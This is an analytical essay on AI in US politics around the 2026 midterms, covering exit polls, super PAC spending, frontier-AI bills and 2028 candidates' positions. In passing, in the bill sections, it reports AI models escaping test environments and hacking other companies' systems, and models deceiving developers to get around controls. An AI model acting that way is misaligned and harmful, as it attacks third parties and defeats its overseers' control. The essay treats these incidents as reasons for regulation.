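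Abbott changed his position so late that he evidently thought the issue could cost him votes. It is less clear whether it did. Voters who wanted to stop data centres may have voted against him for inviting them to Texas, or may have seen little difference between two candidates who both wanted to stop issuing permits. Democrats were also doing well in Texas generally. James Talarico won the Senate race there by 55% to 43% against Ken Paxton, who, unlike Abbott, had not invited the data centres.

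### What the exit poll can and cannot show

The most quoted evidence that AI affected the election is an NBC exit poll. According to Gage, 56% of voters in the poll called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote, but Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) and CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) both describe the question as one about AI data centres. The difference matters because someone worried about electricity bills could call data centres a major factor without having any view on AI models. CBS's figure of "over half" is probably not independent confirmation, since the large networks usually share an exit poll.

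*Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) cites a pre-election New York Times/Siena poll in which voters could name any issue as the most important in deciding their vote. Fewer than 0.5% named AI or data centres, while 22% named the economy. In a pre-election Reuters/Ipsos poll, 3% picked AI as the country's most important problem. Reason cites an October NBC poll in which 3% picked AI data centres as the top issue.

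As with the earlier polls on jobs, the results differ largely because pollsters asked different questions. A voter can call any number of issues a major factor, so the 56% figure would be more impressive if few other issues scored as highly. Some voters may also have called data centres a factor in a choice they had already made for other reasons.

Party loyalty limited how many votes AI could have changed. In the poll ABC News published, 98% of Democrats and 93% of Republicans voted for their own party's House candidate, while independents, a third of voters, favoured Democrats by 56% to 39%. Most Republicans opposed a data centre in their community, according to CBS News, but they still voted overwhelmingly for Republicans.

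Suppose that 560 of 1,000 voters call data centres a crucial or major factor, and that independents are as likely to do so as anyone else. About 185 of the 560 would then be independents. If one in 20 of those independents switched from the Republican to the Democrat because of data centres, about nine votes would move. Each switch takes a vote from the Republican and gives it to the Democrat, so the Democratic lead would grow by about 18 votes in 1,000, or 1.8 percentage points.

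The one-in-20 figure is invented, and the true figure could be zero. But the example shows how a majority can call an issue a major factor when it has changed very few votes. A shift of 1.8 points would be small compared with a national lead of about ten, but it would have been more than enough to decide Minnesota's 1st district, where the margin was about 0.1 points. AI could have decided a few House seats without deciding who controlled the House, because Democrats won 42 more seats than the 218 they needed.

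The exit poll is good evidence that voters had noticed data centres and mostly disliked them, but poor evidence of how many votes the issue changed. It could have shown more if pollsters had asked the same question in 2024, or had interviewed the same people before and after the campaign to see who changed their minds.

### Other evidence on whether AI changed votes

Campaigns acted as if the issue won votes. The Democrats' House campaign committee posts suggested messages online, where super PACs can read them without breaking the rules against coordination. These messages mentioned AI and data centres in almost half of the key battleground races, according to Hashim and colleagues. Many attacked Republicans over tax breaks for data centre developers. One Montana advertisement showed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, warning that AI might cause human extinction. Some Republicans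 also used the issue, and a super PAC that Trump supported attacked Democrats for their links to data centres.

Just before the vote, however, operatives from both parties told the New York Post that attacks on data centres were doing badly with voters. Reason also reports that Democrats who featured data centres in their advertising tended to do worse than Democrats who didn't. It suggests that candidates gained little from opposing data centres once their opponents opposed them too. But Democrats may have used these advertisements in harder districts, where they would have done worse anyway, so the comparison is weak evidence unless it adjusts for how each district normally votes.

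The same problem affects Newsweek's claim that members of Congress with the most pro-AI records were the most likely to lose. The magazine scored every member on AI policy and found that 13 of the 15 House Republicans it listed as defeated were "AI boosters", but it did not compare them with the Republicans who won. If about 87% of all House Republicans were boosters, those who lost would be typical of their party. The list was also incomplete, because Democrats gained more than 40 seats.

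Newsweek scored members of Congress on AI policy from 1 (sceptic) to 5 (booster). Republicans averaged 3.64 on data centres and Democrats 1.97, but the two parties' averages were close on safety, jobs, regulation and national security. Data centres were therefore the one part of AI policy on which members clearly divided by party, although most voters in both parties were on the same side.

Democrats may have benefited from that division. NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge* (2026) reports that battleground voters preferred Democrats on AI data centres by 21 points in a Hart Research poll for Climate Power, an advocacy group. Before the election, neither party had nearly as clear a lead on AI in general. But voters preferred Democrats on nearly everything, so their lead on data centres matters only if it was larger than their lead on prices or health care.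 Climate Power also has an interest in showing that opposition to data centres wins votes.

People who had campaigned on AI were the most confident that it had influenced votes. *Big Tech's Millions Backfired in the Midterms*, an article in the magazine *In These Times* by two leaders of the campaign group Make the Road Action, credits a platform of AI accountability for Will Lawrence's victory over Barrett in Michigan. The group's canvassers repeatedly heard worries about utility bills, losing jobs to AI and technology companies' work for immigration enforcement. In northeastern Pennsylvania, 77% of the voters they surveyed were worried about the growth of data centres. This is useful evidence of what people would say on their doorsteps, but it cannot show how they would have voted if nobody had mentioned data centres.

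If fear of losing jobs to AI had changed many votes, college graduates should have shifted towards the Democrats more than other voters, because they were more exposed to AI and more worried about it. The table compares how different groups voted in 2026 with Pew's figures for the 2024 presidential election.

| Voters | Democratic margin, 2024 | Democratic margin, 2026 | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
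| College graduates | +16 points | +26 points | 10 points |
| No college degree | −14 points | −4 points | 10 points |

The two groups moved by the same amount. This comparison could miss a modest difference, because Pew and the exit pollsters use different methods and midterm elections draw a different set of voters. Some people without degrees also fear for their jobs. But the figures show no sign of a revolt by office workers, and they fit much better with general discontent about Trump and the economy.

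The experts interviewed for *Assessing the Impact of the Midterm Elections on US Tech Policy* (Hendrix, 2026) mostly interpreted the election that way. Alexandra Reeve Givens of the Center for Democracy and Technology said people were calling it "the affordability election". Brian Chen of the research institute Data & Society thought the reaction against Trump would be its most lasting feature, though he also saw a protest vote against AI and data centres. By contrast, *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) argues that anger over data centres helped Democrats win. These views are compatible if data centres were one of many things people blamed for high prices.

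The newsletter Transformer reached a similar conclusion. Before the vote, Hashim and colleagues judged that AI played "a small but meaningful role" by adding to concerns about corruption, job loss and electricity bills. They also took seriously the argument by Brad Carson of Public First that politics is about "stitching together intense voters", even if they are few. Guns and abortion have influenced elections that way. After the vote, Hashim wrote that AI did not seem to have decided people's votes, except in some local races and ballot measures.

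Hashim's judgement fits the evidence best. Carson's argument is more convincing for primaries and very close seats than for this election as a whole, because fewer than one voter in 200 named AI as the issue that mattered most, and some of them would have voted Democratic anyway.

### The "11 for 11" claim

Gage summarises the populist groups' record as "11 for 11", meaning that Tomorrow Together's six targets and Guardrails Alliance's five all lost. She warns that the effect of the groups' money is hard to separate from that of the Democratic wave.

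Husted was on both lists, so only ten people lost. Nine were Republicans, and most were in competitive races in a terrible year for their party. To judge the groups' effect, one needs to know how likely those ten people were to lose anyway. If each had an 80% chance of losing without any help from the populists, and the results were independent of one another, the chance that all ten would lose is:

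0.8^10 ≈ 0.11, or 11%

If each had a 90% chance, it is:

0.9^10 ≈ 0.35, or 35%

Even an 11% chance is not low enough to show that the groups made a difference. The real chance was probably higher because the results were linked. Whatever turned voters against one Republican, such as high prices or Trump's unpopularity, hurt the others too.

Suppose, for example, that a wave year and an ordinary year had looked equally likely beforehand. In a wave, each target would have a 98% chance of losing, and in an ordinary year a 62% chance. Each person's overall chance of losing is still 80%, but the chance that all ten lose is now:

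(½ × 0.98^10) + (½ × 0.62^10) ≈ 0.41, or 41%

Given that the wave happened, only the first part of the sum applies, and the chance rises to 0.98^10, or about 82%. With these invented numbers, a perfect record would be likely even if the groups had spent nothing.

The other races with AI money allow a rough comparison. The populists attacked nine of the 21 Republicans in those races, and all nine lost, but so did 11 of the 12 they did not attack. Other groups were spending in many of those 12 races, so this isn't a proper control group, but it gives no reason to think that the populists' attacks decided the results.

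The wave is a weaker explanation for Gomez's defeat, because he was a Democrat and lost to a more progressive candidate. In These Times describes him as pro-technology and cites a report that called the race an "AI proxy battle". His defeat is probably the best single piece of evidence that AI industry support had become a liability, at least among Democrats in Los Angeles. But Gomez had nearly lost to another Democrat in 2022, before any AI super PAC existed, so he was vulnerable for other reasons.

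### What win rates reveal about the money

Fairshake's claimed win rate of 92% needs the same caution, because it came mostly from safe races. White found that the cryptocurrency network lost three out of four competitive general-election races. Those three losses, including Husted's, cost $58.6 million, about a third of the crypto industry's spending on the midterms.

Fairshake's losses are also weak evidence that its money had no effect. It backed the Republican in all four of those races, so the wave that made the populists' record look better made Fairshake's look worse. The same is true of Leading the Future's three defeats. Graham might have lost by more without the network's help.

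Primaries are a better test of whether spending works because the candidates belong to the same party, so a national swing between parties can't decide the result. Crypto super PACs did better in primaries. Of the $48.5 million they spent in competitive primaries and runoffs, $30.8 million, or about 64%, supported winners. They may have chosen candidates who were already ahead, but the figure is also consistent with money mattering more when fewer people vote and voters can't choose by party. Neither AI network had a comparable record of competitive primaries, apart from the Manhattan race, where outside money helped both leading candidates.

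The groups may still gain influence from results they did not cause. Fairshake did so by claiming credit for Brown's defeat in 2024, when Trump won Ohio by 11 points. The groups can also lose influence after defeats they did not cause, and Hashim expected members of Congress to be less afraid of the industry's super PACs after the election. A politician deciding whether to accept their help will probably remember "Data Center Darline" better than any estimate of how likely Graham was to lose anyway.

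## The federal bills of late 2026 and the candidates for 2028

Within five weeks of the election, members of Congress had three detailed plans for regulating frontier AI. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) contrasts them with politicians' vague calls a few months earlier to "do something about AI". None of the plans is law, but they show what each party is now willing to put in writing.

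### What the three bills would do

The first is a revised version of Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act in the House. The second is the MONITOR Act, which Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, announced in the Senate on December 3, according to Targeted News Service. The third, the SAFE AI Act, is still a discussion draft, on which its sponsors want comments before they introduce it. The sponsors are Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Utah Republican Celeste Maloy, the only Republican behind any of the three bills.

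All three bills would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department, have outsiders test advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. They differ in who does the testing and what the government must decide before a company can go ahead.

| | Revised FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act draft |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sponsors | Trahan (D) | Schiff (D) | Jacobs (D), Beyer (D), Maloy (R) |
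| Who tests models | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Federal safety standards | None that are binding | Developers need approval for each release | Models must meet standards the government sets |
| Power to block | The government can order fixes or a pause if a developer fails to control a catastrophic risk | No release without approval | The Commerce Secretary can block a release |

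The MONITOR Act would bar a developer from releasing an advanced model until the regulator agreed. The revised FRONTIER Act would let a company release a model unless the government stepped in, so a slow or understaffed regulator would matter much more.

Andrew Freedman of Fathom, an organisation that promotes independent verification, defended private testing in a statement published by Capitol Releases. He argued that AI changes too quickly for fixed rules and that a competitive market of verifiers would keep up better. But competition can also reward the most lenient verifier unless the regulator is willing to take away licences. Government evaluators would not depend on the AI companies for business, but the government would have to compete with those companies' high salaries to hire them.

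The SAFE AI Act draft goes furthest. It would require evaluators to test a model before a company used it internally, as well as before release. A company could otherwise use a dangerous model for its own research for months without selling it. The draft would also let CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, limit how fast a company's models improve and require a set level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think these powers would in effect let the centre ban fully automated AI research, in which AI systems build their own successors.

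The draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against other people. If an AI agent broke into a stranger's computers, for example, the victim could sue the developer even if nobody had told the agent to do it. Members of Congress had in mind a real incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face. In August, after that incident, Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, wanted new language on containing models, according to *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026). Jacobs complained in November that companies' models "break out of test environments and hack other companies' systems".

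The draft's main weakness is its timetable. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately, but most of the other measures would not take effect for 18 months. If Trump signed the bill in July 2027, they would begin in January 2029, the month the next president takes office.

None of the three bills would override stronger state laws. Jacobs called her proposal "a floor – not a ceiling" in her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Five months earlier, the leading House proposal would have suspended state laws on AI development for three years.

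### How the FRONTIER Act lost its Republicans

That proposal was the draft by Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte. In July they turned the part about frontier models into a bill, the first FRONTIER Act, with Obernolte as lead sponsor. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, lists four more sponsors: the Republicans Scott Franklin and Erin Houchin, and the Democrats Scott Peters and Subramanyam. Each party therefore had three sponsors.

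The July bill would have created an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security to write rules, license independent verifiers and receive reports of safety incidents. These incidents would have included theft of a model, loss of control over a model, and a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, according to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office. The Under Secretary would have had 180 days to write the main rules. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* points out that the Commerce Secretary could have appointed this powerful official without the Senate's approval.

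In return, the bill would have overridden some state laws. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reported that its Republican sponsors presented this as a way to set uniform national standards. The Alliance for a Better Future, the pro-AI group that later supported Republican Senate candidates, called the bill "a serious step forward".

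Safety advocates liked the oversight in the FRONTIER Act but not its override of state safeguards. Americans for Responsible Innovation objected to the override in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, and also objected that the bill gave whistleblowers no way to report violations. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) had judged the June draft the best federal framework for frontier safety yet proposed, but "net-negative as written" because of its sweeping override of state laws.

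Trahan's revision removes the override of stronger state laws. It also adds provisions that would place independent evaluators inside the largest companies, require developers to report near misses as well as serious incidents, and let the government order a company to fix a problem or pause a model. Trahan says she made these changes after months of feedback and because of new risks, including AI that improves itself. She also cites the Democrats' coming control of both houses, saying the July requirements "once felt like the best we could hope for in a Republican-controlled Congress".

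Obernolte has not signed on to the revision, although Trahan says they are still talking. The obvious explanation is that she removed what Republicans had gained in the deal. But Maloy, a Utah Republican, supports a stricter bill that, like the revision, leaves state laws alone, and she praised it for giving "Utah and other states" room to set their own safeguards. Utah has passed AI laws, and its Republicans have fought to keep them. For a Republican like Maloy, protecting state laws may be a reason to support federal regulation. She is only one member, and it is unclear how many colleagues would follow her.

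Other Republicans have supported narrower measures. In July Nathaniel Moran of Texas and the Democrat Ted Lieu introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require developers of the most powerful systems to be able to slow down, suspend or shut down a model, much as California's SB 1047 would have done (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH*, 2026). In September Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal pressed congressional leaders for a vote on their own AI bill (Solender, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, 2026).

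The administration's Super Intelligence Force has also given frontier developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors. Hashim and colleagues note that the MONITOR Act's licensing system would in effect put Trump's current approach into law. The parties are therefore closer than the list of sponsors suggests on whether the government should be able to stop a model. They differ more on whether a law should specify when officials use that power, and on whether states may go further.

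### The votes a law would need in 2027

The present Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill it has not passed. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in mid-September that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. Democratic leaders will be able to schedule votes from January, but they can't pass a law alone.

The figures in the table are for a vote in which every member takes part and every Democrat votes yes. The ranges cover the possible results of the two House runoffs in Louisiana and the two Senate races still undecided on the morning after the election.

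| Step | Votes needed | Republicans needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pass the House | 218 | None |
| End debate in the Senate | 60 | 4 to 6 |
| Override a veto in the House | 290 | 28 to 30 |
| Override a veto in the Senate | 67 | 11 to 13 |

Even without Trump's support, a bill becomes law if he neither signs nor vetoes it within ten days, not counting Sundays, as long as Congress is still in session. So Democrats need four to six Republican senators and a president willing to let the bill through.

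Finding those senators looks possible, since Hawley and others have already broken with the administration on AI. Overriding a veto would be much harder, because about one in six House Republicans and one in four Republican senators would have to defy Trump. In return for accepting a bill, he would most likely demand that it override state laws, a provision Trahan has just removed. Democrats could try putting safety rules in the annual defence bill, as supporters of preemption tried to do in 2025. Congress overrode Trump's veto of a defence bill in January 2021, so he can't be sure of stopping one, but Republicans who support the defence bill could insist on taking the AI rules out.

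### Amodei's plan and the charge of regulatory capture

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed his own legislation in November in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He wants mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies, and government power to block risky training. He opposes a general pause but wants a company to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before it uses a much stronger model to help build the next one.

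The 90-day wait is the most unusual part. A hypothetical company that used each new model to build the next, and needed 120 days each time, could produce about six generations in two years. With the wait, each cycle would take 210 days, and the company could produce between three and four. The real effect would probably be smaller, because the company could keep working with its older model during the wait. But evaluators would have about three months to find out whether a new model was safe to use for AI research, time they may not have now.

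Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* that David Sacks, who still advises Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", which means that an industry shapes its own regulation to suit itself. Vice President J.D. Vance had made much the same accusation in September, saying that AI companies' requests for regulation felt like a "Trojan horse".

Sacks could point to a bill that Anthropic had quietly circulated in Congress a few weeks before. The draft leaked to Politico in October, and Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarises it. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk also had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Companies could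 pay their own evaluators, as long as the payment did not depend on the results. The bill would also have overridden some state laws.

*Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) judged the draft much weaker than the July FRONTIER Act and said it might make a dangerous release legally harder to stop than it already was. This is plausible, because the administration did not have to prove an imminent risk to 50 people before it took Claude Fable 5 off the market in June. Anthropic said the draft reflected proposals it had been making openly since June. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the company promised to revise the bill after safety advocates reacted angrily.

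The October draft is good evidence that Anthropic will try to shape regulation to suit itself. But Anthropic did so by making the rules weak, whereas Vance worries that large companies will use strict rules to keep out smaller ones. If weak rules are the danger, the remedy is a stricter bill that Anthropic did not write, and all three bills in Congress fit that description at least in part.

The November plan is harder to explain as self-interest. A waiting period would most hurt the company with the strongest model, which is often Anthropic, by giving its rivals time to catch up. Sacks's charge is more convincing about who would write the details, because regulators will need technical advice on what counts as a "much stronger" model, and few people outside the leading companies could give it.

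### What the likely candidates have said and done

Presidential candidates can take positions on AI without having to pass legislation. *The 2028 Democratic Hopefuls on AI and Data Centers* (Beeton, 2026) describes how quickly they responded after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September. Within a day, at least 22 governors and members of Congress had replied to his post with calls for regulation, and all but three were Democrats. The table separates such statements from official actions.

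| Likely candidate | Stated position | Record in office |
| --- | --- | --- |
| J.D. Vance (R), vice president | Heavy regulation would help China and the biggest companies | Serves in an administration that has fought state AI laws |
| Ron DeSantis (R), governor of Florida | Has distanced himself from Trump's support for the industry | Opposition to Trump's position is mostly in speeches |
| Gavin Newsom (D), governor of California | Wants Washington to regulate AI development | Vetoed SB 1047 in 2024; signed SB 53 in 2025 and two more bills in 2026 |
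| J.B. Pritzker (D), governor of Illinois | Wants immediate action by companies and Washington | Illinois adopted its law on yearly safety audits while he was governor |
| Chris Murphy (D), senator from Connecticut | Wants strict regulation that still lets research continue | Voted to remove the ban on state AI laws in 2025 |
| Ro Khanna (D), representative from California | Wants a federal agency, and criminal penalties for releasing uncertified models | Objected to SB 1047 in 2024 |
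| Pete Buttigieg (D), former transportation secretary | Wants regulation like that of nuclear energy and aviation | Holds no office |

Newsom has changed the most. He vetoed a bill that would have required yearly audits, and two years later, the day after Coxon resigned, he signed a law on independent audits and assessments of AI models. Curi (2026) reports in *Newsom's big AI swings put 2028 in focus* that he had also issued an executive order on AI by September 18. He wrote in 2024 that California might well have to act alone, and he has now signed more frontier AI legislation than anyone else likely to run. Both facts would help him answer a rival who accused him of following the polls.

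Khanna's record is similarly inconsistent. He was one of the eight California House Democrats who wrote to Newsom opposing SB 1047, but he now wants something tougher than that bill. His September statement was politically riskier than most because his district includes much of Silicon Valley.

Votes in Congress are less useful for comparing the candidates. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ten-year ban on state AI laws, and Murphy, Jon Ossoff, Mark Kelly and Chris Van Hollen were all in the majority. Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, had left the Senate by then.

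Of the likely candidates, Vance has the clearest position on jobs. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Where the candidates stand on AI*, reports that Vance expects AI to raise wages and create industries, and quotes his claim that it "will never replace human beings". He would need a different message if unemployment among graduates rose sharply before 2028, since he will be defending the administration's record. The Democratic statements that Beeton quotes are about the danger to humanity, not work. In September, after a year of bills on retraining and unemployment insurance, the likely candidates still treated AI mainly as a safety problem.

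Data centres should be an easier subject for Democrats. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that Stokel-Walker cites, 42% of registered voters said limiting data-centre construction was very important to them or the most important issue. Vance belongs to an administration that promotes data centres. The subject is harder for Democratic governors, who have to decide on permits and tax breaks for specific projects. Construction unions are likely to object if governors refuse.

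In the statements Beeton quotes, no Democrat asks for a pause. Buttigieg said AI "of course" threatens humanity, but he cited nuclear power and aviation as models, and both industries operate under licences and inspections. Murphy said explicitly that he wanted research to continue. Bernie Sanders and Elizabeth Warren have backed a pause, so the question could still divide a Democratic primary.

### Who gets to write the 2028 message

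Members of both parties have already advised candidates on what to say about AI. Moran argues that Republicans who want to win in 2028 should answer voters' worries with safeguards that still let the country move fast. His kill switch bill fits that advice, because a company can build a shutdown system without slowing its research. Trahan wants Democrats to promise more than protection from disaster. She writes that people want to know who is responsible if an AI agent harms them and whether their jobs will still exist in five years.

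Trahan and Moran disagree more about competition with China than about safeguards. Trahan considers the China argument "debunked" because California's frontier law took effect in January and the leading companies are still there. This is weak evidence, since the law mostly requires disclosure, it has been in effect for less than a year, and companies would be slow to leave the place where their staff live. California's experience does show that a modest safety law need not drive an industry away.

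Democratic strategists are also paying for research on AI as a campaign issue. Mills and Curi's *Democrats see AI hate as winning issue heading into 2028* (2026) said the party was testing the AI backlash as an issue for the presidential race even before the midterms. On November 13 Tomorrow Together announced a research programme, with $1.1 million to start, on how Democrats should talk about AI and what they should offer. ABC News' *Democratic political group launches new push to shape AI agenda* (2026) reports that the announcement came at a party conference in Denver, where the analyst David Shor said Democrats were watching "the birth of a new political issue". Maddie Kriger, who runs the group's programmes, said the group also wanted to be ready for worse AI incidents in the coming year.

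The group's co-founder Rob Flaherty said that trust on AI had been "a jump ball" and that Democrats now led. His claim of a Democratic lead may be premature. Ortutay and Sanders reported a September poll in which 67% of adults disapproved of how Trump was handling AI, but Democrats led Republicans by only two points on whom people trusted. Flaherty's more favourable view may have come from the issue of data centres, on which Democrats had a large lead in one campaign group's poll.

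OpenAI also wants to influence the debate. The day after the midterms, its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, published an essay predicting that AI would be the top issue of 2028. Lehane (2026), in *Special Edition*, compares the moment to 1932, when Franklin Roosevelt offered a New Deal to people who felt powerless in an industrial economy. He urges candidates to find a "third path" between those who want no speed limits on AI and those who would leave control to "a self-appointed elite". He wants candidates to help people regain control of their lives by using AI, "not by shielding them from AI".

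This framing suits OpenAI, which sells AI, because it treats wider use of AI as the source of people's power. It also leaves out most of the people in the debate, since Trahan, Schiff and Maloy want elected governments to set the limits and belong to neither of Lehane's groups. Lehane takes safety seriously enough to make it the first of his five questions for candidates, but OpenAI's president has paid for a campaign against legislators who tried to pass safety laws.

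Both sides can cite polls in their favour. A poll by Transformer and the firm PF Global found that voters want the next president to back an AI slowdown. Lehane reports that his own polling found 66% support for continued development and only 24% for a pause. The two results need not conflict, because someone who wants AI to develop more slowly but not stop would have to choose "continue" if the only other option were a pause.

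Lehane's own figures can also be read less favorably for the industry. His 66% combines 53% who want stronger safeguards and oversight with only 13% who would continue without them. Adding the 53% to the 24% who want a pause gives 77% who want AI companies to face more restraint than they do now.
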